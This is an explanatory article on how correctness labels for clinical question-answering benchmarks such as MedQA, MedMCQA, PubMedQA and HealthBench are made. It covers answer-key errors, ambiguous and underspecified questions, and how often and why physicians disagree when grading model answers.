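# Correctness labels in clinical question answering when experts disagree

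## What is a correctness label in clinical question answering, and who decides it?

Clinical question answering means answering questions about patients, diseases and treatments, such as which drug to give, which test to order, or what might be causing a set of symptoms. Language models now do this through public chatbots and tools inside hospital record systems. To measure how well a model does this, researchers ask it a set of questions and give each answer a correctness label, which marks it right or wrong.

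A correctness label always comes from comparing an answer with a reference standard, which is whatever the evaluators have agreed to treat as the truth. For a multiple-choice test, the standard is the answer key. For other tests, it may be the judgment of a panel of physicians, a clinical guideline, or a record of what happened to the patient. People create all of these standards, and they can be wrong or disagree with others who know just as much.

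### One question, from writing to scoring

An 18-month-old child has acute otitis media, an infection of the middle ear. Only one ear is infected, and no fluid is draining from it. The pain is mild and began this morning, and the child's temperature is 38.2°C. What should the doctor do first?

The person who writes this as an exam question chooses which facts to include and which answer options to offer. Suppose the five options are amoxicillin (an antibiotic), observation with a follow-up visit, ear tubes, a decongestant and a CT scan, and the writer marks amoxicillin as correct. A researcher later copies the question and its key into a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing models. If a model picks observation, a short script compares the letter of that option with the key and records the answer as wrong.

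Nobody along the way asked whether observation is good medicine. In the United States it is, according to the American Academy of Pediatrics' current guideline, *The diagnosis and management of acute otitis media* (2013), which covers uncomplicated cases in children from six months to 12 years old. For a child under two with one infected ear, no discharge and no severe symptoms, it recommends "antibiotic therapy or additional observation". Its footnotes count any of these as severe: a temperature of 39°C or more, ear pain lasting over 48 hours, or a toxic appearance. The doctor and family decide together, and if they choose observation, the doctor must arrange follow-up so that antibiotics can start if the child worsens or has not improved within 48 to 72 hours. MSD Manuals' *Guidelines for Using Antibiotics in Children With Acute Otitis Media* gives the same two choices. Guideline Central's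 *AAP Diagnosis and Management of Acute Otitis Media Guideline Summary*, last updated in May 2026, still lists the 2013 version.

So the label "wrong" means only that the model and the question writer chose differently.

Even the script involves judgment. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) noticed that models tested on *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, were losing marks for correct choices because they had not followed the formatting instructions. The team wrote a more lenient script, which accepts the letter, the text of the option or both. It still marks a right answer wrong if the model states it in the middle of a paragraph. It also marks a wrong letter followed by the right text as wrong, which is a defensible choice.

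### Where the labels came from

Medical AI researcher Qiao Jin writes on his blog that multiple-choice questions dominate the field largely because scoring them doesn't require clinicians. He names MedQA as perhaps the most common benchmark of this kind.

Di Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) introduced MedQA in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*. Its English part has 12,723 questions in the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination, 1,273 of them reserved for testing. Jin and colleagues list three study websites as sources, Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio, and say they mixed real exams with mock tests. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, instead write that the questions came from the National Board of Medical Examiners, the body responsible for the exam. Going by Jin and colleagues' list, question-bank authors rather than an examining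 board probably decided which answers count as correct for much of MedQA.

The paper describes no direct check of those answers. Two doctors reviewed a random sample of questions to see whether a collection of textbooks held enough evidence to answer them, and for the US questions it did in 88% of cases. This is at best an indirect check of the answer key. The researchers also deleted one wrong option per question at random, to stay within fair use. If they did this to the ear-infection question, there would be a one-in-four chance of deleting "observation", the only option that makes the question difficult, and otherwise "observation" would remain as a wrong answer.

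MedMCQA is much larger, with 193,155 questions modelled on the entrance exams for postgraduate medical training in India. Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022), in *MedMCQA*, took the 182,822 training questions from mock exams and online test series. The development and test questions come from two official exams, so their answer keys at least have the backing of an examining body. The team checked the form of the questions extensively, removing duplicates, questions without exactly four options and questions that relied on an image or table, and running everything through a spelling and grammar tool. The paper does not describe any review of whether the official answers were medically right.

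*MedXpertQA* (Zuo, Qu and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a review is possible. Licensed physicians checked all 4,460 questions in the benchmark and corrected most of the faulty ones they found, but 223 could not be fixed. In the text-only part alone, 399 questions had options that did not fit. These counts are a poor guide to the quality of ordinary exams, because language models had reworded the questions and added options before the physicians saw them.

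The labels in *PubMedQA* (Qiao Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) come from annotators rather than an exam. The dataset uses research articles whose titles are questions, for example whether taking statins before bypass surgery reduces atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The task is to answer yes, no or maybe from the article's abstract. Two M.D. candidates labelled 1,000 of these questions, but only one of them could read the article's conclusion. They kept the labels they agreed on, discussed the rest, and dropped any question they could not settle. This is a simple form of adjudication, a further review that settles a label when annotators differ. More often, a third expert or a panel does it. Dropping the unsettled questions makes the dataset tidier, but it also removes the cases on which informed people disagree.

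On the 500 test questions, the annotator who saw the conclusion matched the final label 90.4% of the time, and the other annotator 78.0%. Jin and colleagues calculate that as few as 1% of the labels could be wrong. They multiply the two error rates (0.096 × 0.22 ≈ 0.02) and halve the result, presumably because two people who both err will not always pick the same wrong label. The 1% looks more like a lower bound than a best estimate, because the calculation assumes that the two err independently, and a confusingly written abstract will tend to mislead both. The error rates are also measured against labels that the same two people settled.

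A PubMedQA label records the answer supported by one article's results. According to the dataset's annotation rules, most research questions strictly deserve a "maybe", because the answer nearly always changes under some conditions. To keep the task from becoming trivial, the annotators wrote "yes" whenever the article's results pointed to yes. The "yes" for statins is based on patients who had bypass surgery at one hospital, where 16% of those on statins developed the rhythm disorder afterwards, compared with 33% of the others. The label would stay the same even if a later trial contradicted that finding.

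A script can't grade a free-text answer by matching it to a letter. One alternative is to compare the answer with a reference answer. Another is to use a rubric, as in HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Each rubric criterion is a single statement about the answer, such as "tells the parents when to bring the child back", that a grader marks as met or not met. For the ear infection, the rubric's writer decides whether to give credit for both treatments or for only one.

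The grader is often a language model (an LLM grader) that assigns correctness labels to another model's answers. For one set of open-ended exam questions, Warner and colleagues instruct the grader to assume that the reference answer is correct, though often incomplete. They remark that some newer models have enough knowledge to correct poor reference answers, which they call both a benefit and an issue. When a grader does this, it is unclear whether the label came from the person who wrote the reference or from the model.

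### Three different faults

In *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, Saab, Tu and colleagues (2024) tested Google's medical model Med-Gemini and had at least three US physicians re-answer each MedQA test question, judge the official answer and say whether the question was missing any information. They then sorted the faulty questions into label errors, questions with missing information and questions with several correct answers. Separating these categories is useful because each needs a different fix.

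A key error occurs when a question's official answer is wrong or out of date. Suppose the child's temperature were 39.5°C and the question writer had marked "observation" as correct instead of amoxicillin. The key would be wrong under the American guideline, which calls for antibiotics in severe cases, and should be changed. Real key errors can be hard to confirm. *From Small to Large* (2026) reproduces a question for which twelve models all chose to assess the patient and summon help, while the official answer was to check the pulse. Their agreement suggests the key may be wrong, but models that learned from similar texts can share a mistake. The paper recommends only a review, since no clinician had adjudicated the question.

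An underspecified question omits a fact, figure or test result needed to answer it. If a question about a child's infection omits the child's temperature and the duration of the pain, nobody can tell whether the infection is severe. A physician who reviewed samples for Warner and colleagues found a MedQA question that referred to a photograph of a woman's nails but didn't include it. A MedMCQA question on the concentration of the eye drug tropicamide offers 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 without units. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) also reports text-only questions that refer to a missing chest radiograph. A model that matches the answer key on such a question does so partly by guessing. Someone has to restore the missing information or drop the question.

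An ambiguous question is complete but has more than one medically defensible answer. The original ear infection question is an example, because the doctor has every clinical finding the guideline requires and two options remain. Two careful doctors with the same chart could still advise differently. Leaving out the parents' wishes does not make the question underspecified, since a preference is not a finding about the patient, though the line between ambiguous and underspecified questions is a little fuzzy. The answer key has to accept both options, since switching it from one to the other would not fix the problem.

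All three faults cause label noise, the difference between the labels in a dataset and the labels it should have. Noise is random if it is unrelated to the score being tested, as when a typist mistypes a few answer keys, and systematic if it is related. Suppose a benchmark's keys are out of date mostly where guidelines have recently changed, and a well-informed model is confident on exactly those questions. The benchmark will then mark correct answers wrong mostly where the model is most confident.

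### Measuring agreement and confidence

Inter-annotator agreement is how often independent annotators give the same label. The raw percentage overstates how well they agree, because two people who mostly answer "correct" will often agree by chance. Kappa corrects for this. If two physicians each mark 70 of 100 answers correct, and they give the same label to 80, chance alone would produce agreement on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. Kappa is their agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Alpha is a related measure that can be used with more than two annotators and with missing labels.

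Researchers check LLM graders in the same way, by comparing their labels with people's. The totals can be close even when the labels differ on individual answers. For example, physicians might mark 38 of 50 answers correct and the grader 40. If the grader passed four answers that the physicians failed and failed two that they passed, it agrees with them on only 44 of 50, or 88%.

A confidence estimator is a method that scores how likely an answer is to be correct. Saab and colleagues have their model answer the same question several times and measure the spread of the answers with entropy, which is zero when all the answers match. If nine answers are amoxicillin and one is observation, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and it rises to 1 bit if they split five to five. High entropy counts as low confidence, although the answers may also split evenly because both are good.

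The two most important properties of such scores are calibration and AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove correct. Of 100 answers given at 80% confidence, about 80 should be right, and if only 65 are, the estimator is overconfident. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. For example, if two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two incorrect ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible correct-incorrect pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. An estimator can rank answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for instance if it gives every right answer 0.51 and every wrong one 0.50.

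Neither number can be computed without correctness labels. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026), for example, uses MedMCQA for the medical part of its comparison, so its medical results for each estimator depend on exam answer keys.

Confidence estimators, LLM graders and error detectors are oversight tools, which are systems that check a model's answers for people. Their scores can trigger action. For example, Med-Gemini searches the web and answers again when the entropy of its answers exceeds a set threshold. A hospital could use the same design to make a system abstain or call a clinician, but it would need labelled answers to choose the threshold.

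Suppose it wants 95% of unsupervised answers to be right, and 190 of the 200 test answers scoring above 0.8 are labelled "correct", so the threshold passes. If six of the ten "wrong" answers were in fact acceptable, like observation for the ear infection, the true figure is 98%, and clinicians are being asked to review more answers than necessary. If instead six of the 190 "correct" answers matched errors in the answer key, the true figure is 92%, and patients are getting answers that a clinician should have seen first.

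## How often is the answer key itself wrong?

Nobody has a general figure for clinical benchmarks, because thorough checks by physicians are rare. The most detailed check covers the MedQA test set. Between 7% and 21% of its questions are unfit for scoring, depending on how one counts the physicians' votes. Errors in the answer key are the smaller part of this, affecting about 2.9% of all questions on the stricter count.

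### Relabelling MedQA

In *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, Saab and colleagues had 18 primary care physicians relabel the 1,273 questions, with at least three physicians per question. Each physician first saw the question and its four options without the key, and selected every option that seemed appropriate, which could be none or several. The physician then noted whether the question referred to something missing, such as a figure or a lab result, and whether having it would change the answer. After that, the physician saw the official answer and could keep or revise the original choice.

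A physician's final choice counted as a vote for a key error if it left out the official answer, and as a vote for ambiguity if it included two or more options. In the ear infection question, the key is amoxicillin, but observation is equally acceptable. A physician who picks observation and adds amoxicillin after seeing the key votes for ambiguity, while one who stays with observation alone votes for a key error. The split between the two faults therefore depends partly on how willing physicians are to add a second answer.

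With so few ratings per question, the result could depend heavily on which physicians rated which questions. To measure this, the team drew a committee of three for each question from the physicians who had rated it, with replacement, so the same physician could fill more than one seat. The team removed the questions that the committees voted to flag and recalculated the model's accuracy on the rest. It did this 1,000 times and reported the averages and how much the results varied between rounds.

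Under a unanimous rule, which requires all three reviewers to flag a question, an average of 7.4% of questions were flagged, or about 94. Of all questions, 3.8% were missing information, 2.9% (roughly 37 questions) had a likely error in the answer key, and 0.7% were ambiguous. A majority rule, which requires only two reviewers, discards up to 20.9%, or about 266 questions.

The reason for the gap is easiest to see with a question that exactly three physicians rated:

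| Physicians who flagged the question | Chance of removal, unanimous rule | Chance of removal, majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1/27 (4%) | 7/27 (26%) |
| 2 of 3 | 8/27 (30%) | 20/27 (74%) |
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 100% |

The two rules give counts that differ nearly threefold, which means that many objections came from only one or two of the people who rated a question. If physicians had mostly objected to the same questions, the counts would be similar.

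The paper's agreement figures are consistent with this. Individual ratings matched the unanimous verdict on whether the answer key was wrong 87.6% of the time, which the paper describes as high. Unanimous committees flagged only 2.9% of questions, so most of the other 12.4% of ratings must have rejected a key that the committee accepted. Adding 2.9% and 12.4% suggests that a single physician who had seen the official answer still rejected it roughly 15% of the time.

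Neither voting rule gives the true rate. The physicians were generalists answering questions from many specialties, spent an average of 255 seconds on each, and were not told to look anything up, so some of their objections are probably mistakes. But seeing the key may also have led some of them to drop a valid objection. The answers of two physicians overlapped by about 50% on average before they saw the key and by about 75% afterwards. Some of that rise must come from physicians recognising a better answer, and some is probably deference. The 2.9% is best read as the share of keys that several generalists rejected even after seeing them.

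The 0.7% figure for ambiguity is less certain and should be read only as a lower bound. Saab and colleagues say ambiguity is hard to judge because most of the questions ask for the "best" or "most likely" option, and it is often unclear whether only one option qualifies. After they excluded questions with other faults, physicians selected an average of 1.065 options before seeing the key and 1.119 after. Some physicians seem to have added the official answer to their own instead of switching to it.

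### How the model did on the faulty questions

Removing the flagged questions raised Med-Gemini's accuracy from 91.1% to 91.8%, give or take 0.2 points. The rise is small because the model was already matching the key on most of the questions that came out. If x is its accuracy on the removed 7.4%, then

0.926 × 91.8 + 0.074 × x = 91.1,

which gives an x of about 82%. The majority rule raised accuracy to 92.9%, and the same calculation gives 84% on the removed fifth of the test set.

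The model missed about 18% of the flagged questions, compared with 8% of the rest. Its answers to the flagged questions also varied more from one attempt to the next. But these questions account for only about 17 of its roughly 113 mistakes, or about 15%. Under the majority rule the share is about 37%, so how many of the model's errors can be attributed to bad questions also depends on the voting rule.

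Much of the 82% is easy to explain. A question that refers to a missing photograph may be easy without it, and the key to an ambiguous question is one of the good answers. The model's matches with wrong keys are harder to explain. Even if it matched the key on every question that was ambiguous or had missing information (4.5% of the test set), it must also have matched over half of the wrong keys to reach its total (1.6% of the test set, out of 2.9% with key errors). If it did about as well on the 4.5% as on the test set overall, it matched closer to 70% of the wrong keys. A solver who always knew the right answer would never match a wrong key, and one who guessed among four options would match it 25% of the time.

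One possible reason is that the model had memorised the keys. MedQA's questions come from public study websites, so the questions and their answers could have been in the model's training data. Med-Gemini also searched the web for up to four rounds when its answers were inconsistent, and a search could have returned the question itself.

There is direct evidence that some models memorise benchmark questions. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Agents Bench for Complex Medical Reasoning*, gave models the first half of a question and measured how closely their continuations matched the second half. Some open models reproduced questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, with over 95% of the characters right, while OpenAI's models showed little sign of this. A model that has memorised a question's wording has probably memorised the keyed answer too, but this method does not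 prove it.

The model could also have learned the question writers' mistakes without seeing the test questions. Google fine-tuned it on 10,177 MedQA training questions and kept its written reasoning for further training only when that reasoning reached the official answer. If the answer key for the training questions named an outdated first-choice drug, for example, the model would learn to prefer that drug on the test too.

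Given how the physicians worked, the key is probably right and the physicians wrong in some of these cases, but the published figures don't show how many. Specialists with access to references could find out by reviewing the 37 or so questions again.

OpenAI's o1 shows the same pattern as Med-Gemini. Zuo and colleagues cite its later score of 96% on MedQA. Even if all its errors were on flagged questions, o1 must have matched the answer key on nearly half of those questions.

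### The medical questions in MMLU

MMLU has 57 subjects, several of them medical. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) drew 100 random questions from each subject and checked whether the question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether that option was the one in the key. They traced questions to their original sources where possible, and otherwise looked for support in textbooks and on the websites of bodies such as the World Health Organization. They estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions are faulty.

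Virology was by far the worst subject, with 57 faulty questions out of 100. The key was wrong in 33 of these, and another 14 questions were unclear. The six subjects that medical evaluations normally use (anatomy, clinical knowledge, college biology, college medicine, medical genetics and professional medicine) together had only nine faulty questions out of 600, or 1.5%, three of which had wrong keys.

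These results are not enough to conclude that these subjects have error rates several times lower than MedQA's. The paper's authors annotated the questions themselves rather than recruiting physicians. They applied their own judgment, but tracing a question to its source mainly shows whether the answer was copied correctly, so an answer that was already out of date in the source could easily be missed. The samples are also small, and one fault in 100 questions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

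The virology errors are a useful comparison because many seem to be copying mistakes. Gema and colleagues found wrong keys on simple questions, such as one about how a pandemic is described, and suspect that the answers were scrambled during extraction from a textbook. Models score badly on such questions, as they should when the key is wrong. Llama 3.1 405B scored 57% on virology overall and 93% on the sound questions. If the hundred audited questions are typical of the subject, it matched the key on about 30% of the faulty ones, not far above guessing. The same calculation for the other nine models compared gives between 28% and 40%.

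When MedQA's answer key was wrong, Med-Gemini chose the key's answer somewhere between 50% and 70% of the time. That is well above the rate expected if the key errors were random slips, so most of them probably are not.

Gema and colleagues also raise the possibility of memorisation, because models did at least as well on the faulty questions in professional law and formal logic as on the sound ones. The law result is weak evidence for this, because 11 of the 18 faulty law questions had more than one correct option, and a model can match the key on those with ordinary knowledge.

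### Hard benchmarks collect bad keys

As models improved, researchers began building harder benchmarks by keeping the questions that models get wrong. This method is very likely to keep questions with wrong answer keys, because it counts a model's correct answers to them as mistakes.

Suppose 300 of 10,000 questions have a wrong key, and a model misses 10% of the 9,700 questions with correct keys, or 970. If it also contradicts 270 of the wrong keys, a benchmark made of the questions it is marked wrong on has 1,240 questions, and 22% of them have a wrong key, up from 3% in the original set. If the model instead matches half of the wrong keys, as Med-Gemini seems to, the share is still 13%.

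Zuo and colleagues built MedXpertQA by cutting 37,543 questions to 4,737 according to difficulty, and then had physicians check the result. They removed a question if any of the weaker models answered it correctly in all four attempts, and kept it if all eight models missed it. They also used human examinees' response records to remove easy questions. Both filters can keep questions with wrong keys, because a question looks hard when most people choose the right answer and the key names another.

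After near-duplicates were removed, the physicians reviewed 4,683 questions and deleted 223 (4.8%). They were told to check the original question for factual errors first and mark it invalid if they found any, so the review could catch errors in the answer key carried over from the original questions. But the published counts have no category for a wrong key, so they don't separate these errors from faults that the rewriting introduced.

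Shao and colleagues' benchmark, MedicalAgentsBench, has 862 questions from eight datasets, including MedQA, MedMCQA and MedXpertQA. They kept a question only if fewer than half of the models they tested matched its key, so they mostly excluded easy questions rather than faulty ones. GPT-4o scored 88.2% on the full MedQA test set and 32.2% on the hard subset.

The team takes the low scores as confirmation that the questions demand deeper reasoning. Four medical students rated the reasoning depth of 180 questions and found the hard ones deeper, but their ratings measured the number of reasoning steps, not whether the key was right. The benchmark has nine subsets averaging about 96 questions. If only a third of MedQA's 37 likely key errors got through the filter, they would make up about an eighth of a subset of that size. Wrong keys could therefore account for an unknown part of the drop from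 88.2% to 32.2%.

Other developers have dropped suspect benchmarks. In *Aloe-Vision*, Guasch-Martí, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) left out PathVQA and VQA-RAD, two sets of questions about medical images, because they had manually inspected them and found incorrect reference answers and questions unrelated to the image. They give no error rates, so their findings cast doubt on those datasets but don't help estimate how often answer keys are wrong.

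### Checking only the disagreements

A full audit takes a lot of time. At 255 seconds per rating and three ratings per question, the MedQA relabelling took physicians at least 270 hours. Reviewing only the 113 or so questions on which Med-Gemini's answer differed from the key would have taken 24 hours. People do this informally whenever they read through a model's errors and find a bad question.

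A review of only the questions a model was marked wrong on can't find errors that the model shares with the key. It also can't lower the model's score, because the reviewer can only leave each question marked wrong, delete it, or mark the model's answer correct.

Reviewing only the questions on which a model disagrees with the answer key can move its score in the wrong direction. For example, a model might match the key on 900 of 1,000 questions when 30 of the key's answers are wrong. Suppose it matches 18 of those wrong answers and gives the right answer to the other 12 questions. A review of the 100 disagreements finds the 12 errors and raises the score from 90.0% to 91.2%. A review of all 1,000 questions also finds the 18 answers that were wrongly marked correct, and the score falls to 89.4%.

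The MedQA audit covered every question, which avoided this problem, but deleting the faulty questions still favoured the model. If the physicians were right about the key errors and those keys had been corrected instead, Med-Gemini would have lost at least roughly as many points as it gained. Its accuracy would have stayed at about 91% at best and could have fallen to 90%.

Gitau, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stage Fine-Tuning of Pathology Foundation Models with Head-Diverse Ensembling*, trained a model to sort images of white blood cells into 13 types. Hospital haematologists reviewed all 1,789 training and validation images where the model's answer differed from the label. They judged the label wrong in 54.5% of cases and the model wrong in 34.9%, and considered both answers defensible in the remaining 10.6%.

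The haematologists also reviewed 1,954 training images on which the model and the label agreed. Both were wrong in 8.0% of these images, and another 6.4% were ambiguous.

The sample was stratified by cell type, which can give rare and difficult types more weight than they have in the dataset, so the 8.0% is not an overall rate. But even a far lower rate would matter, because the model agreed with the label on roughly 36,700 of the about 38,500 images in the training and validation sets. The disagreements contained 975 label errors. If more than 2.7% of the agreements are also mislabelled, most of the label errors are among the agreements, which a review of disagreements does not check.

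Some of this agreement comes from training, because the model had learned from these same labels, including the wrong ones. A language model may likewise have learned from an exam's answer key. The percentages won't carry over to MedQA, because reading a blood cell is a different task from answering a clinical question, but scoring models against MedQA's answer key will also miss errors in the key.

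Another shortcut is to ask a model directly to find faulty questions. Gema and colleagues tried this with four models in 2024. Claude 3 Opus, given retrieved passages, flagged up to 84% of the faulty questions but also a great many sound ones. Newer models should do better, but a model that makes the same mistake as the key will still tend to accept the key's answer.

Reviewing all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements takes less time and avoids the blind spot. For MedQA and Med-Gemini, the review could cover the 113 disagreements and 200 of the 1,160 agreements, which would take physicians about 66 hours. If they found four answer-key errors in the sample, the best estimate would be 23 among all the agreements, with a plausible range of about 6 to 58.

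## How often do physicians disagree about an answer, and why?

When two physicians mark the same answer against the same standard, they disagree roughly one time in five. They disagree less on short exam answers and much more on questions from real consultations. Missing information is the best-documented cause, but it probably explains only a minority of the disagreements.

### HealthBench

The largest set of such marks comes from HealthBench, which OpenAI built from 5,000 realistic conversations between a model and either a member of the public or a health professional. Each conversation ends with a message for the tested model to answer. According to *Health-SCORE* (2026), 262 physicians contributed to the benchmark over 11 months.

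Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) describe HealthBench's design in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*. The conversations fall under seven themes, such as emergency referrals and responding under uncertainty. Each physician-written criterion belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality or instruction following. Each is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for harmful or misleading content. The grader adds up the points for all the criteria an answer meets and divides by the total positive points available. Negative scores count as zero.

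Suppose the rubric for the child's ear infection gives 8 points for arranging follow-up, 4 for advice on pain relief and −6 for recommending a CT scan. An answer tells the parents to "come back if she gets worse", recommends a scan and doesn't mention pain relief. If a physician counts "come back if she gets worse" as arranging follow-up, the answer scores (8 − 6) / 12, or 0.17. A stricter physician might not count it, and the score would then be zero.

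HealthBench's creators collected marks from 186 physicians to see how often physicians differ in this way and to check the benchmark's LLM grader. Each mark records whether one physician thought one answer met one criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed all 60,896 marks in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The marks cover 29,511 cases, each a combination of one conversation, one answer and one criterion. Exactly two physicians marked 94.1% of the cases, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all cases.

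### Why 90% agreement can mean very little

Whether 22.5% is a lot depends on how often physicians would split by chance. Suppose two raters mark 100 answers and agree on 90 of them. They split on the other ten, with each rater marking five correct that the other marks incorrect. Kappa depends on what the 90 shared marks were:

| Both "correct" | Both "incorrect" | Split | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
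|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | 5 and 5 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |
| 45 | 45 | 5 and 5 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |

In the top row, each rater marks 95 answers correct, so chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), just below zero. The raters never marked the same answer wrong. Their labels could be used to estimate that about 95% of the answers are correct, but not to identify which ones are wrong.

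HealthBench falls between these two rows. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so two people marking at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). The physicians actually disagreed on 22.5%, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.36.

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark, has almost the same raw agreement but a higher kappa. Two separate groups, of 90 and 45 physicians, marked the same answers from 11 models against 30 criteria per case, which gave 82,500 decisions made by both groups. The paper reports agreement as macro-F1, the average of one score for "met" marks and one for "not met" marks. Each score is twice the number of decisions to which both groups gave that mark, divided by the total number of times the two groups used it. Macro-F1 ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 across the models, with a mean of 0.772.

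Each group marked a little over half of the criteria as met, so a macro-F1 of 0.772 means they agreed on roughly 77% of decisions. They would have agreed on 50% by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.54. HealthBench's physicians also agreed on about 77% of cases, but they passed most answers, so much more of their agreement could have been due to chance.

Some researchers report an adjusted kappa that ignores how common each label is. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) includes one that equals twice the raw agreement minus one. This is raw agreement on another scale, so it is 0.80 in both rows of the table, which have the same raw agreement.

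Percent agreement and kappa diverged in the study's data. Physicians agreed on 89.1% of the answers from the small model Gemma 3 4B, few of which were correct, and on 82.9% of those from the larger Gemma 3 27B. But kappa was lower for the 4B model (0.618) than for the 27B model (0.656).

### From exam answers to real consultations

Agreement is highest when the question has a short factual answer and the physicians can see a reference answer. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) asked six medical experts to mark models' free-text answers to exam questions, and measured a Fleiss kappa (the version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.921. This figure overstates agreement because it comes from a small set of control items, annotators could discard questions they considered invalid, and the researchers had removed the one annotator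 who stood out from the others.

Philipp and colleagues used similar material, flashcards that German medical students use to prepare for their state exam, but found a more typical level of agreement. Ten physicians marked five models' answers to 200 questions without discussing them. Pairs of physicians agreed on 84.1% of the answers, with an average kappa of 0.612. An answer had to be "sufficiently complete" as well as accurate to count as correct, and physicians can judge completeness differently even when they all see the reference answer.

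Physicians agree less when they have to judge how much a finding matters. In *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025), two emergency physicians read real cases in stages and, at each stage, rated how much a new finding changed the likelihood of several diagnoses, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). They gave the same score only 52.6% of the time. But their rankings of the final diagnoses had a correlation of 0.766, so they largely agreed about which diagnoses were more likely and differed more over degree. *ER-Reason* cites a similar study of emergency notes in which physicians scoring lists of possible diagnoses agreed exactly 54% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51.

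The lowest agreement comes from questions that doctors had asked because good evidence was lacking. *Evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for supporting real-world information needs* (Dash, Thapa and colleagues, 2023) used 66 questions that clinicians had sent to a consultation service at Stanford, which answers them by analysing the records of similar patients. One clinician asked how many spine surgery patients develop blood clots or bleeding with and without preventive drugs.

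Twelve physicians compared the service's report on each question with answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models are obsolete, but the physicians' disagreement is still informative. They marked "agree", "disagree" or "unable to assess" for whether each answer was similar to the report and would lead them to the same action. Fleiss kappa was 0.138. On about half the answers (29 of GPT-3.5's and 35 of GPT-4's), no verdict won a majority of the 12 physicians.

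Individual physicians' verdicts varied even more than this suggests. Of GPT-4's 66 answers, 61 received at least one "agree," 64 at least one "disagree," and 63 at least one "unable to assess." At least 56 answers must therefore have received all three verdicts.

Part of the disagreement comes from the study's design. The physicians had to give a single verdict on whether an answer resembled the report and whether it would lead to the same action, though an answer can do the first without the second. Some reports were also inconclusive because the service had found too few similar patients. Dash and colleagues deliberately gave the physicians no protocol for resolving differences, because a clinician reading a model's answer at work would not have one either. A clearer form and some training would probably have raised the kappa, though it's hard to say by how much.

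### Strict physicians are not the main problem

Little of this disagreement appears to come from some physicians being stricter than others. Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variance of the HealthBench marks, counting "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, into three parts. The physician giving the mark accounts for 2.4% of the variance. The criterion being applied accounts for 15.8%, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. The remaining 81.8% is specific to the case.

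The remaining 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and differences between good and bad answers that both physicians recognised, because the statistical model has no separate term for the case.

The split rate can roughly separate the two. If two physicians disagree on about 22% of cases, the variance of the marks within a case is half that, or 0.11, and the total variance is 0.18. So about 61% of the variance comes from physicians disagreeing about the same case, including the 2.4% that comes from some physicians being stricter overall. About 23% comes from differences between answers on which physicians agree.

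The 2.4% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points, so a fairly strict physician would pass 69% of cases and a fairly lenient one 82%. But these differences cause few of the splits. If every physician were equally strict overall, the split rate would fall only from about 22% to 21%. The rate also barely changed when Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual marking patterns.

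The same pattern appears in ClinConsensus, where the two groups had overall pass rates of 51.0% and 54.3% but disagreed on nearly a quarter of individual decisions. Physicians mostly differ over particular answers, rather than one being consistently stricter than another.

The criterion also explains little of the variance in whether physicians disagree (3.6% to 6.9%, depending on the method). Predicting disagreement from features such as answer length and the wording of the criterion gave an AUROC of only 0.58, and predictions from numerical representations of the full text were no better than chance.

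### Missing facts and genuine uncertainty

The clearest lead comes from tags that physicians had assigned, by consensus and in a separate exercise, to 711 of the HealthBench prompts. They recorded whether a prompt had uncertainty that more information could reduce, such as missing context or ambiguous wording, only uncertainty that is inherent in the medicine, or neither. Borgohain and Mariathas compared how often physicians split in each group:

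| Type of uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Split rate | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

The odds of a split are the number of split cases divided by the number of unanimous ones. When context is missing or the wording is unclear, the odds are 28.0 / 72.0, or 0.39, about 2.55 times the odds of 0.15 when there is no uncertainty.

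The tags explain only about 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians split, but a cause can account for many splits even when nobody can predict which cases will split. If supplying the missing information lowered the split rate in the bottom row to 13.2%, about 500 of the roughly 1,640 splits in the tagged cases (31%) would disappear.

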